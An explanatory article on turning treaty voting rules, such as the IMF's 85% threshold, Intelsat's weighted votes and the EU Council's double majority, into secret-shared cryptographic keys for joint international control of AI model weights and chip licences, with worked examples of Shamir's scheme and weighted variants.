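# Turning treaty votes and vetoes into cryptographic keys for joint control of AI

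## What does it mean to turn a treaty's voting rule into keys?

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret among several holders so that certain groups of them can recover it and all other groups learn nothing about it. The secret is usually a key, a short number that unlocks encrypted data or produces digital signatures. Its inventors proposed the technique in 1979 with safes, company cheques and stored data in mind.

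Treaties that found international organisations contain a similar rule in legal form, which sets how many members must agree before the organisation acts, how much each vote counts and whether anyone holds a veto. The rule works only as long as members honour it, and a state that physically holds the jointly owned thing can ignore a lost vote. If several states owned an AI model together, they could give each voting member (a state, or a bloc acting as one) a piece of the key that controls the model, and choose the pieces so that the groups able to use the key are exactly the groups able to win the vote. A member that lost the vote would then also be unable to use the key. One concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for building artificial general intelligence jointly, in which the founding members could decrypt a model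 only if two-thirds of them agreed.

### What the keys could guard

The most obvious thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. Members would encrypt the weights and split the encryption key, which is a few dozen bytes long, while a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains that the key needs splitting because encrypting it under a second key only leaves the second key to protect.

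A key that locks a model's weights no longer protects them once members have decrypted the model onto an ordinary machine, where somebody can copy it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would reduce this risk. A second processor, sealed into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, possibly so that only other approved chips could decrypt them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stricter arrangement called "shared model governance", in which nobody can train or run the model unless all parties agree. The parties might each hold part of the model, or compute on it while it stays encrypted.

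Members can also use a key to authorise an action. They sign a message, for instance that a given version of a model may go to a given set of data centres, and a device checks the signature before it acts. Shamir's own example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one piece of the signing key, and the signing machine accepts any three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. For AI, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sketches chips that start a workload only after all parties have signed it, and calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the same control over large training runs in a proposed agreement among chip-producing states. Both papers describe separate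 signatures from each party, whereas Shamir's example splits one key, but in either case the treaty's drafters must decide whose approval is enough.

Chip licences are the third candidate. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could require an expiring licence signed by all or a majority of a set of governments. Without a new licence, the chip would stop or run only a short list of permitted tasks. Changes to the rules that the chips enforce could also require signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of participants. A deadlock over renewing a licence would stop or restrict chips that are already running, whereas a deadlock over decrypting a model leaves the model locked and changes nothing.

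By early December 2026, no state or joint laboratory had publicly adopted keys of this kind for an AI model. In April, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. Ansari put shared cryptographic control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative", having found no prototype and no settled answer on how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, who picks the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari rated off-switches built into chips one step higher, as needing research and development.

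The joint bodies that might use such keys are new. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty creating an intergovernmental AI body, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). On 2 December, the French presidency announced a European laboratory, EFAI, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). *Intelligence artificielle* (Libnanews, 2026) lists seven participating countries and describes a non-profit research laboratory with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. EFAI is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so it has no model to protect with keys yet. Its members could split an encryption key using ordinary software, but nobody has built chips that rival states would all trust to check signatures and licences.

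### Shamir's scheme on a small scale

Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a key. To keep the numbers small, we choose a key between 0 and 10, in this case 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, so counting wraps around to 0 after 10, as hours do on a clock.

Someone, whom cryptographers call the dealer, draws a random slope between 0 and 10. Say it is 3. That gives the line 5 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Each member's share is the value of the line at that member's own number:

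- Member 1 gets 5 + 3 = 8.
- Member 2 gets 5 + 6 = 11, which wraps around to 0.
- Member 3 gets 5 + 9 = 14, which wraps around to 3.

Two points determine a line. If members 1 and 3 pool their shares, the value goes from 8 to 3 over two steps. The change is −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so each step adds 3. Going back one step from member 1's share gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Members 1 and 2 can find the secret without working out the slope, because it is always twice the first share minus the second. Here that is 16 − 0 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

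Now suppose member 1 tries to find the secret alone. A share of 8 fits a secret of 0 if the slope was 8, a secret of 1 if the slope was 7, and a secret of 10 if the slope was 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope. So member 1 has a one in eleven chance of guessing right, the same as someone with no share. A faster computer would not help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

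In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, member 1 could tell from a share of 8 that the secret was smaller than 8. The wrap-around removes that clue. The dealer must also allow a slope of 0, because otherwise member 1 could rule out 8 as the secret. In real use the prime is vastly larger than 11 to make guessing hopeless, though Shamir requires only that it exceed both the secret and the number of holders.

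If three members must agree, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to fix. In general, a quota of *k* calls for a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Any *k* shares determine the polynomial, but *k* − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely, by the same argument as before.

Shamir compared his scheme with a textbook puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that only the other six can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Under Shamir's scheme, each scientist carries one number no longer than the secret.

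The dealer can compute a share for a new member without changing anyone else's, provided the quota stays the same. Removing a member is harder, because no one can check that a departing state has destroyed every copy of its share. The dealer can instead draw a new polynomial with the same starting value and issue the remaining members new shares of the same secret. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so the departed state's share becomes useless if the remaining members all destroy their old shares, which they have to trust each other to do.

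### Why a share is a vote

In the example, four groups can recover the key: members 1 and 2, members 1 and 3, members 2 and 3, and all three together. Cryptographers call the list of such groups the access structure, and each group on it an authorised set. The list is monotone, which means that adding members to an authorised set always produces another authorised set. This is because if members 1 and 2 can recover the key by themselves, they can still do so when member 3 joins them, by leaving the third share unused. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, remark that it is hard to imagine a meaningful way of sharing a secret without this property.

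Voting theorists had defined the same object decades earlier, in the theory of simple games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. A simple game is a set of players and a non-empty list of winning coalitions, where a winning coalition still wins if more players join it. Replacing "winning coalition" with "authorised set" gives the definition of an access structure. *Hierarchical Simple Games* (Gvozdeva, Hameed and Slinko, 2011) states that, from the viewpoint of game theory, access structures are simple games.

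Under this match, contributing a share is the same as voting yes. Voting theorists call a member whose share never makes a difference a dummy, meaning that any winning coalition that includes the member would still win without them. Results about voting rules also apply to keys without any new proof, including results on which rules can be expressed with weights and how much influence a given member has. Slinko, Desmedt and Mo (2021), in *Framing in Secret Sharing*, treat secret sharing as the cryptographic implementation of a power-sharing agreement about some activity, such as launching a nuclear warhead.

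The keys match the voting rule on who can act, but not on why they act. A member that votes no, one that abstains and one whose delegate is absent all do the same thing by withholding a share. Anyone who steals a share can cast that member's vote.

Secret sharing is more useful to treaty drafters because it can implement more complex rules than "any two of three". In 1987 Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki proved that every monotone access structure has a secret sharing scheme. As Benaloh and Leichter describe the method, for each authorised set the dealer splits the secret into fresh random numbers that add up to it, one for each member of that set.

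A rule might allow A and B to act together, and C and D to act together, but no other pair. No weighting of votes produces this rule. Working modulo 11 again, with 5 as the secret, the dealer might give A the number 9 and B the number 7, which add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. The dealer might then give C the number 2 and D the number 3, which also add up to 5. A and C learn nothing about the secret by combining 9 and 2, because the numbers come from separate random splits, and with a piece of each split missing, either sum could be anything. The same reasoning covers any unauthorised set under any monotone rule, because such a set lacks at least one piece of every split.

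The method's drawback is the number of pieces it requires. For the eleven scientists it needs 462 splits, one for each group of six, and each scientist holds 252 numbers, the same figures as for the padlocks. At 32 bytes per number, each holder stores about eight kilobytes, which is negligible for a state. But for a simple majority among 193 states, each state would have to hold more than 10⁵⁶ numbers, while Shamir's scheme requires only one per state.

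Benaloh and Leichter close much of this gap. They write the rule as a formula built from "and", "or" and "at least so many of", then divide the secret step by step, from the outermost operation down to the individual members. A short formula gives few shares. They also show by counting that most monotone rules for large groups have no short formula, so the method needs many shares for those rules. This should rarely be a problem for a treaty, because diplomats have to be able to write the rule in a paragraph or two, and a rule of the form "at least so many of these and at least so many of those" is already a short formula.

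### Permission, prevention and the record

A vote in a treaty body permits an action, gives opponents a chance to prevent one, and usually leaves a record of who decided. Split keys perform the first of these functions most directly. An authorised set of keyholders can act without asking anyone else, and no other set can act. This does not depend on a court or on good faith.

Shamir observed that the choice of quota gives a large enough majority the authority to act and a large enough minority the power to block. With a quota of *k* among *n* members, any *n* − *k* + 1 who withhold their shares leave the others one share short of the quota. Blocking takes two of the three members in the small example, and five of nine when the quota is five. Under a unanimity rule, any single member can block a decision, and Shamir warned that such a veto can paralyse the group.

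But members can block only what still needs the key. Withholding their shares has no effect on a copy of the weights that has already been decrypted, or on chips that never check for a licence. Petrie and colleagues point out that sending a "stop" message doesn't solve this, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can keep the message out. They therefore prefer licences that expire.

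Unlike in an ordinary vote, the quota also determines how well the key withstands loss and theft. With a quota of five out of nine, the members can lose four shares to fire or sabotage and still recover the key, and spies who steal four learn nothing about it. If the drafters raise the quota to eight for political reasons, the key becomes harder to steal, but losing two shares makes it permanently unrecoverable. If two members leave with their shares, the organisation can amend its charter to lower the voting quota, but the seven remaining shares still cannot recover the key.

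Shamir's scheme provides almost no record of who took part. Once members 1 and 2 have recovered the line 5 + 3x, they can calculate its value at 3, which is member 3's share. They could then use the key and present shares 1 and 3 as proof that member 3 took part. Slinko and colleagues call this framing, and conclude that it makes a forensic investigation impossible. They also give a repair for schemes with a simple quota, in which the dealer picks random points on the curve instead of 1, 2 and 3 and tells each holder only its own. Nobody can then compute an absent member's share. Even so, the recovered key is the same number whichever members recovered it, so it can't identify them. If a treaty requires a record of who approved, the split key has to be supplemented, for example with a separate signature from every member that approves.

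## How do votes weighted by contribution become key shares?

States that pay different amounts into a joint project usually expect different numbers of votes. In a scheme from Shamir's 1979 paper, the dealer gives each member one share per vote, and the number of shares needed to recover the key equals the number of votes needed to pass a decision. Shamir's example is a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque. An ordinary executive holds one share, a vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one colleague.

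The dealer still draws one random polynomial, and a member with five votes receives five shares, each the polynomial's value at a different point. The member can therefore contribute only some of its shares or pass a few to an ally. Drafters can forbid this in a voting rule, but they cannot build the ban into the polynomial.

### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis, has 191 members and weights their votes mainly by their subscriptions, the money they pay in. The IMF calls a subscription a "quota", but here "quota" means the total weight needed to act. Each member gets one vote per 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) of its subscription, plus some basic votes. The IMF fixes the total of all members' basic votes at 5.502% of all votes. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08%,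 Germany 5.31%, France and the United Kingdom 4.03% each, Italy 3.02%, India 2.63%, Russia 2.59% and Brazil 2.22%, according to figures that Petróczy took from the IMF's site for *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). Most everyday decisions need half the votes and major ones need 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025).

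To turn the 85% rule into a key, the dealer could create 10,000 shares, one for each hundredth of a percentage point of the vote. The US would hold 1,649, Japan 614 and China 608, and any 8,500 shares would recover the key. This rounds the weights slightly, and exact weights would require one share per vote. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists 831,407 votes for the US, then 16.53% of the total, which implies about 5.03 million votes in all and a threshold of about 4.28 million. At 32 bytes per share, the US would store 26.6 megabytes. Ethiopia, which has 4,459 votes according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026), would store about 143 kilobytes.

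Any government can store that much. The computation is more demanding, because the steps needed to recover the secret by the textbook method grow with the square of the quota, here about 18 trillion. Faster algorithms exist, but if members want to sign messages jointly without ever rebuilding the key, each share acts as a separate signer. An organisation of 191 states then has to run a protocol for five million signers.

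Weighted keys also need replacing more often than keys with a fixed quota, because a quota of 85% rises with the total number of votes. If new members added 500,000 votes to the IMF's total, the treaty would require 4.70 million votes, but the old polynomial's threshold would still be 4.28 million, or 77% of the new total. The dealer would therefore have to reissue every share.

### How a quota creates a veto

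When votes have weights, a group of members can block a decision if its combined weight exceeds the total minus the quota. With a quota of 85%, blocking takes more than 15%. The US can block alone, since the other 190 members hold only 83.51%. Japan, China and Italy can also block together, with 15.24%, but replacing Italy with India lowers their share to 14.85%, which is not enough.

The same members have less blocking power over decisions with a lower quota. The IMF requires 85% of the vote to allocate special drawing rights and 70% to suspend a member's voting rights. Blocking a suspension therefore takes more than 30% of the vote, and even the US, Japan and China together hold only 28.71%. Since the quota fixes the degree of the polynomial, an organisation with quotas of 50%, 70% and 85% needs three separately split keys, and the devices controlled by those keys must be configured to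 match each key to its kind of decision.

A current dispute at the IMF shows how such a veto works. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in members' subscriptions, with 92.86% of the voting power in favour (IMF, 2023). The increase takes effect only once members with 85% of total subscriptions have consented in writing (IMF, 2025). The US holds about 17.4% of subscriptions, which exclude the basic votes, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it. Lawder and Shalal report that a US budget bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out. In August the IMF's board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November.

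The governors could not have reached 92.86% without the US, so the American governor must have voted for the increase that Congress then delayed. If the decision had required a key, the outcome would have depended on whether the Treasury or Congress held the American key shares. A treaty that uses keys therefore has to specify which part of each government holds them, a question that a voting rule can leave to national law.

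Drafters can also choose weights that create vetoes. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, express this rule by giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the ten others a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The weights add up to 45, so a combined weight of 7 is enough to block a resolution, and any permanent member can do so alone. The five permanent members together have a weight of 35 and need four others to reach the quota. Forty-five shares are enough to express this rule.

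A veto that comes from voting weight lasts only while the state holds enough of the votes. If the US share of IMF votes fell to 15%, the US would lose its veto even if the 85% rule stayed the same. A mandatory key share, which every group would need to use the key, would give a state a veto that does not depend on its weight.

### Intelsat's rule as a single quota

Intelsat's voting rule looks harder to encode because it had two conditions. The US, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite communications system, with votes weighted by expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint AI project, partly because its voting rule gave the US primary control and its allies a real say. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision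 needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so these decisions also needed some European votes.

A single quota of 72.6% covers both conditions. The other members hold 39.9% in total and cannot reach 72.6% without the US. The US cannot reach it without 12.5% from the others. With one share for each tenth of a percentage point, the dealer would issue 1,000 shares, of which the US would get 601, and set the quota at 726. (For some of these decisions the requirement fell after 60 days of deadlock, which a fixed quota cannot reproduce.)

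The quota would have needed regular adjustment, because the founders' voting shares shrank in proportion as new members joined. New members could hold at most 17% of the votes in total. Forethought gives the resulting minimum for the US as 50.5%, although cutting 60.1% by 17% would leave 49.9%. At 50.5%, "the US plus 12.5%" means a quota of 63%. If the dealer had reissued the key shares with the new weights but kept the old quota of 72.6%, the US would have needed 22.1% from its allies instead of 12.5%.

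Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US at 40% of the votes. If the members had wanted to keep the earlier rule under that cap, a quota of 52.5% would have failed, because the others, with 60%, could have met it without the US. The dealer could still have encoded the rule, because key shares don't have to match treaty votes as long as the same groups can approve a decision. The US would get 60 shares, the others would get one share per percentage point, and the quota would be 72.5 shares. Doubling every number would avoid the half share.

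### Different weights, same rule

Suppose two states hold 49% of the votes each, a third holds 2%, and a decision needs 51%. Any two of the three states can then pass it, but no state can pass it alone. The key can therefore be split into three shares, one per state, with any two required, instead of a hundred shares, one for each percentage point of the vote.

In the original Council of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never affect the outcome, as Petróczy recalls. It would have mattered only if the countries in favour had exactly 11 votes without it, and the other five countries all had even numbers of votes. The weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 with a quota of 6 give the same rule with eight shares instead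 of 17. Luxembourg would receive no share, which its government might find harder to accept than a vote that never affects the outcome, though neither gives it any influence.

For a small organisation, a computer can search by brute force for the smallest weights that bring every group that should win up to the quota and keep every group that should lose below it. Seven members form only 127 groups, but the IMF's 191 members form more than 10⁵⁷, far too many to list, and there is no easy shortcut. Tonkikh and Freitas (2023) point out in *Swiper* that even checking a proposed set of small weights against a looser standard amounts, in general, to the knapsack problem, a classic hard problem in computer science.

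### Rounding the weights

The alternative to an exact equivalent is to round the weights, though the key will then treat some groups wrongly. *Swiper* rounds weights for blockchains, where a participant's weight is often the money it has at stake and can run to billions of units. The method replaces the weights with a much smaller number of "tickets", each with one key share. The designer sets two weight thresholds, and any group above the upper one must hold more tickets than any group below the lower one. A ticket quota can then separate these groups. Groups between the thresholds may fall on either side of the quota.

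To assign tickets, the program multiplies every weight by the same factor, adds a fixed fraction and rounds down. It then searches for a small factor that still meets the requirement. With *n* members, a lower threshold α and an upper threshold β, Tonkikh and Freitas prove that the number of tickets never needs to exceed

(α + β)(1 − α) *n* / (β − α).

The limit on tickets depends on the number of members and the width of the band, not on the size of the original weights. For 191 members and a band from 84% to 85%, the limit is about 5,160 tickets, a thousandth of the IMF's five million votes. The US would hold around 850 tickets and store 27 kilobytes. Real distributions often need fewer tickets than the limit. For the blockchain Aptos, with 104 participants and a total weight of 847 million, *Swiper* needed 437 tickets to separate two-thirds from three-quarters, compared with the formula's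 limit of 589.

By the IMF's figures, if Japan, China and Italy refuse, the other members hold 84.76%. They have lost the vote, but their share falls inside the band, so they may have enough tickets to use the key anyway. The US keeps its veto because the other 190 members together hold 83.51%, which is below the band's lower threshold. If the designer widened the band to run from 83% to 85%, those 190 members might be able to use the key despite a US refusal.

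The designer can instead put the band above the quota, from 85% to 86%. No group that loses the vote can then use the key, but some groups that win may be locked out. For example, all the members except Japan, China and India together hold 85.15% of the votes, which falls inside the band. For a key that unlocks a powerful AI model, this seems the better error, because locked-out members can look for one more supporter, while nobody can undo an unauthorised release. A wrongful lockout does more damage if the key controls a licence that keeps chips running.

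Blockchain designers worry less about the band because they typically assume that attackers hold less than a third of the weight. They only need to prevent the attackers from using the key by themselves and ensure that the honest participants can use it without them. Tonkikh and Freitas also describe a way to restore the exact threshold. Participants first broadcast their votes, and honest ones release their shares only after seeing enough weight in favour. This works against a dishonest minority, but it would not stop a coalition with 84.76% of the IMF's votes if all its members wanted to go ahead, because they could skip the voting round and pool their shares.

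Issuing few tickets can also leave small members with none. In one setting, *Swiper* distributed 293 tickets among the 42,920 participants of the blockchain Algorand, so more than 42,000 of them got none. This is a bigger problem for a treaty body than for a blockchain, because even the treaty body's smallest members must answer to their parliaments.

### Longer shares instead of more shares

Another approach gives each member a single share, which is longer for members with more weight. Garg and colleagues develop it in *Cryptography with Weights*, using the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

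Take three members, A with weight 2 and B and C with weight 1 each, and a quota of 3. The secret is 5, out of the possible secrets 0 to 6. The dealer picks a random number below 1,000 that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, say 425, and hands out other remainders of the same number:

- A gets the remainder on division by 101, which is 21.
- B gets the remainder on division by 11, which is 7.
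- C gets the remainder on division by 13, which is 9.

A and B can work out the hidden number, because 425 is the only number below 1,000 that fits both of their remainders. They then divide it by 7, and the remainder is the secret. A and C can do the same. B and C can narrow the number down to seven candidates, from 139 to 997, but each leaves a different remainder when divided by 7, so every possible secret is still equally likely.

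A alone has ten candidates, which cannot be spread evenly over seven secrets. Secrets 0, 3 and 6 match two candidates each and the others match one, so A has learned a little about the secret. To make such leaks negligible, the dealer chooses a hidden number so large that any losing group has vastly more candidates than there are secrets. Like rounding, this leaves a gap between the weight needed to recover the secret and the weight at which a group learns practically nothing.

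The gap can be narrow, though. For a 32-byte key, 384 bits is enough, with 256 to cover all possible keys and 128 to make the leak negligible. If those 384 bits represent a tenth of a percentage point of the IMF's votes, the US would hold one remainder of about eight kilobytes. Rounding to the same precision would take up to 49,000 tickets.

| Method for the IMF's 85% rule | What the US stores | Groups the key may treat wrongly |
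|---|---|---|
| One share per vote | 26.6 megabytes | None |
| Tickets, band of one point | About 27 kilobytes | Those with 84% to 85% |
| Tickets, band of a tenth of a point | About 260 kilobytes | Those with 84.9% to 85% |
| Remainders, gap of a tenth of a point | About 8 kilobytes | Those with 84.9% to 85% |

Drafters who want exactness and have enormous weights can use Benaloh and Leichter's method of dividing a secret along a formula. Amos Beimel and Enav Weinreb later found formulas of manageable length for every weighted rule, however large its weights. *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing*, by Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb, puts the resulting share size on the order of *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the number of members. In theory this is a great improvement on Shamir's method, which can need shares that grow exponentially with *n*. For 191 members, however,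 the expression comes to about 10¹⁷ (with logarithms to base 2), far more than the 831,407 numbers that the US would hold under the plain method. Beimel and Weinreb's earlier work also has a second scheme with much smaller shares, whose security assumes that certain computations are too hard for an attacker.

### When one number per member is enough

The best possible scheme, called ideal, gives each member a share no longer than the secret. Shamir's original scheme is ideal when all members have equal weight, but with unequal weights an ideal scheme is sometimes impossible. Beimel and colleagues give the example of four members with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a quota of 3. Any scheme for this group must give at least one member a share longer than the secret. Shamir's method gives two numbers to the heaviest member and one to each of the others, so it exceeds the ideal by only one number.

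Large, uneven weights don't always require many shares. Another of their examples has nine members with weights 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 24, 24, 24 and 24 and a quota of 92. Working through the combinations shows that a group wins if it includes all four members of weight 24, or if it has at least five members, including at least two of the heaviest five. This rule has an ideal scheme that uses nine numbers in total, whereas one share per unit of weight would take 182.

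Beimel and colleagues proved that a weighted rule has an ideal scheme exactly when it takes one of three forms:

- It is a hierarchical rule with at most three ranks, in which a group wins if it has enough members of some rank or above.
- It is one of two particular kinds of rule that sort the members into three classes and count how many come from each. The nine-member example belongs here.
- It combines two smaller weighted rules that each have an ideal scheme, with a group of lighter members taking the place of a single member in the rule for the heavier ones.

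In their example, five members have weight 1, three have weight 3, and the quota is 6. Any two heavy members can meet the quota, and so can one heavy member with any three light ones. The dealer splits the secret into four shares, any two of which recover it, and gives one to each heavy member. The dealer then splits the fourth share among the five light members so that any three can recover it. Each member holds one number, so the scheme uses eight numbers instead of 14, one for each unit of weight. In a treaty, the five small states would form a bloc that acts as a fourth large member whenever three of them agree.

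The theorem left open which of these combinations have weights. Hameed and Slinko settled this with a test from voting theory: if some winning groups can swap members among themselves and all become losing groups, no weights fit the rule, because swapping leaves the total weight unchanged. They found that an ideal weighted rule is a nested chain. It starts with rules of the form "any *k* of *n*", each taking the place of one member in the rule before it. At most one of the more complicated building blocks can follow, a limit they call the main surprise. In one special case, the chain can also end with a group in which any single member is enough.

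In the treaty example, this means that weights can still express the rule when one bloc replaces a large member, but not when two blocs, side by side, each replace one. Suppose a second bloc of five small states replaces another of the three large members. One remaining large member wins with three states from the first bloc, and the other wins with three from the second. If the two groups swap one small state each, both lose, because each then has a large member, two states from one bloc and only one from the other. No weights can produce that rule, but the dealer can still give every member a single number by splitting two of the four shares instead of one.

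## How can one key require several majorities at once?

Many treaties count the same vote in more than one way. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, counts both the states in favour and their populations. Some international funds count both their member countries and the money each has paid in. A dealer can build such a rule into a key using the method of Benaloh and Leichter, which splits the key according to each "and" and "or" in the rule.

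Suppose A has paid 60% of a project's costs, B 25% and C 15%, and a decision needs two of the three members and 60% of the money. To require both conditions, the dealer splits the key into two random parts that add up to it and shares each part under its own condition. If the key is 5 and arithmetic is modulo 11 as before, the parts could be 9 and 7, which add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. The dealer shares the 9 along the line 9 + 4x, giving 2 to A, 6 to B and 10 to C, so that any two members can recover it. Only groups that include A have paid 60%, so the dealer gives the 7 to A. A can then recover both parts with either B or C. B and C can recover the 9 together, but the missing part could be any number, so they learn nothing about the key.

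An "or" is simpler. The dealer shares the whole key twice, once under each condition, and a group that meets either condition can recover it.

Each sharing needs fresh random numbers. In the earlier rule, which lets either A and B or C and D act together, the dealer split 5 separately for each pair. If the dealer had given C and D the same 9 and 7 as A and B, A and D could have added their numbers and recovered the key without being entitled to it. Benaloh and Leichter prove that with fresh randomness at every step, a group that doesn't satisfy the rule learns nothing about the key, however deeply the conditions are nested.

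### The rule as a matrix

The rule in the example is equivalent to "A and (B or C)", and in that form it needs only one number per member. The dealer draws a random number *r*, gives A the key plus *r*, and gives B and C *r* itself. If the key is 5 and *r* is 8, A gets 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and B and C each get 8. Subtracting B's or C's number from A's recovers the key, since 2 − 8 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

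A small matrix describes the whole scheme. The first column says how many times the key goes into each share, and the second says the same for *r*:

| Member | Key | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The key corresponds to the row (1, 0), which cryptographers call the target. A group can recover the key if it can produce the target by adding and subtracting multiples of its own rows. A and B can do this because (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and so can A and C, because C's row is the same as B's. B and C can't produce the target together because they have only copies of (0, 1), and no multiple of that row has a 1 in the first column.

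The matrix also shows why losing groups learn nothing about the key. If the key were one higher and *r* one lower, A's share would be the same, so A alone cannot tell one key from another. The key could also change by any amount without affecting the shares of B and C. Linear algebra guarantees that, for every group, either its rows combine to give the target or the key can take any value without changing the group's shares.

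This is linear secret sharing, in which members recover the key by adding up fixed multiples of their shares. Slinko and colleagues point out that the matrix can be public because only the key and the random numbers need to stay secret. Shamir's scheme is a special case. In the first example, with the line 5 + 3x, the three members had the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Twice the first row minus the second is (1, 0), which is why twice the first share minus the second gave the key.

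A member with several shares has several rows. Complexity theorists call a matrix whose rows are labeled with members' names a monotone span program, and its size is the number of rows. Each row produces one number for one member, so the size is also how many numbers the members must store in total. The "and" and "or" steps both produce matrices of this kind, so a dealer can turn any rule built from them into a single matrix.

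### The EU Council's double majority

The Council adopts most EU laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, this requires at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states. Otherwise, under the treaty text quoted in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*, "the qualified majority shall be deemed attained".

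That last provision creates a second way to win. If at most three states fail to support a proposal, they are too few to block it, so 24 states can pass a law whatever their population. The full rule is therefore:

(at least 15 states **and** at least 65% of the population) **or** at least 24 states.

An abstention counts as a vote against, just as it would with a key.

The dealer splits the key into two random parts. Each state gets one share of the first part, and any 15 shares recover it. The states get shares of the second part in proportion to their population. To implement the "or", the dealer also shares the whole key separately, giving each state one more share, and any 24 of these recover it.

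The population figures for 2026 come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). With one share for each tenth of a percent, rounded to the nearest whole number, the states hold these population shares:

| State | Shares | State | Shares | State | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 185 | Portugal | 24 | Ireland | 12 |
| France | 152 | Sweden | 23 | Croatia | 9 |
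| Italy | 132 | Greece | 23 | Lithuania | 6 |
| Spain | 109 | Hungary | 21 | Slovenia | 5 |
| Poland | 83 | Austria | 20 | Latvia | 4 |
| Romania | 42 | Bulgaria | 14 | Estonia | 3 |
| Netherlands | 40 | Denmark | 13 | Cyprus | 2 |
| Belgium | 26 | Finland | 12 | Luxembourg | 2 |
| Czechia | 24 | Slovakia | 12 | Malta | 1 |

The population shares add up to 999 because of rounding, and the quota is 650. Every state also receives two extra shares, which gives Germany 187 in total and Malta three. At 32 bytes per share, Germany stores about six kilobytes. The whole scheme is a matrix with 1,053 rows, one per share, and 688 columns: one for the key, one for the random number that splits it in two, and 686 for the random coefficients of the three polynomials.

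The dealer must choose fresh random coefficients for each polynomial. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have about 66% of the population and hold 661 population shares, which is enough to recover the population polynomial and all its coefficients. If the dealer had reused the first 14 of those coefficients in the polynomial that requires 15 states, any of the five could subtract the known terms from its share of that polynomial and obtain the other part of the key. The five states would then have the whole key, even though it is supposed to require 15 states.

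Rounding causes a different problem close to 65%. Suppose every state except Germany, Spain, Romania and Bulgaria supports a proposal. The 23 supporting states have 294,093,737 inhabitants, about 188,000 more than the law requires, so they win the vote. But they can't use the key, because they hold only 649 population shares and are one state short of the 24-state route.

The error can also let states use the key after losing the vote. If France, Italy, Belgium, Austria, Finland, Lithuania and Malta refuse, the remaining 20 states fall about 186,000 people short of 65%, but they hold exactly 650 population shares, which is enough to use the key.

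The dealer can rule out the second kind of error by rounding every state's population down and leaving the quota at 650. Each share then represents at least 0.1% of the population, so 650 shares represent at least 65%. Rounding down removes nine shares from the table, one each from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Portugal, Croatia, Slovenia and Luxembourg. Some groups with between 65% and 66% of the population would be unable to use the key, but any group of 15 or more states with at least 66% could use it.

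Reproducing the population condition exactly takes much larger weights. Kurz and Napel (2015) warn in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* that rounding populations even to the nearest thousand changes which groups win. They calculated the smallest whole-number weights that match the condition exactly for the 28 members and populations of 2014. These weights add up to 29.3 million, or about one unit for every 17 inhabitants. At one share per unit of weight, Germany would have stored about 149 megabytes of shares.

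The Council updates its population figures every January, so the dealer would have to reissue the population shares each year. The shares used to count states could stay the same until a state joined or left.

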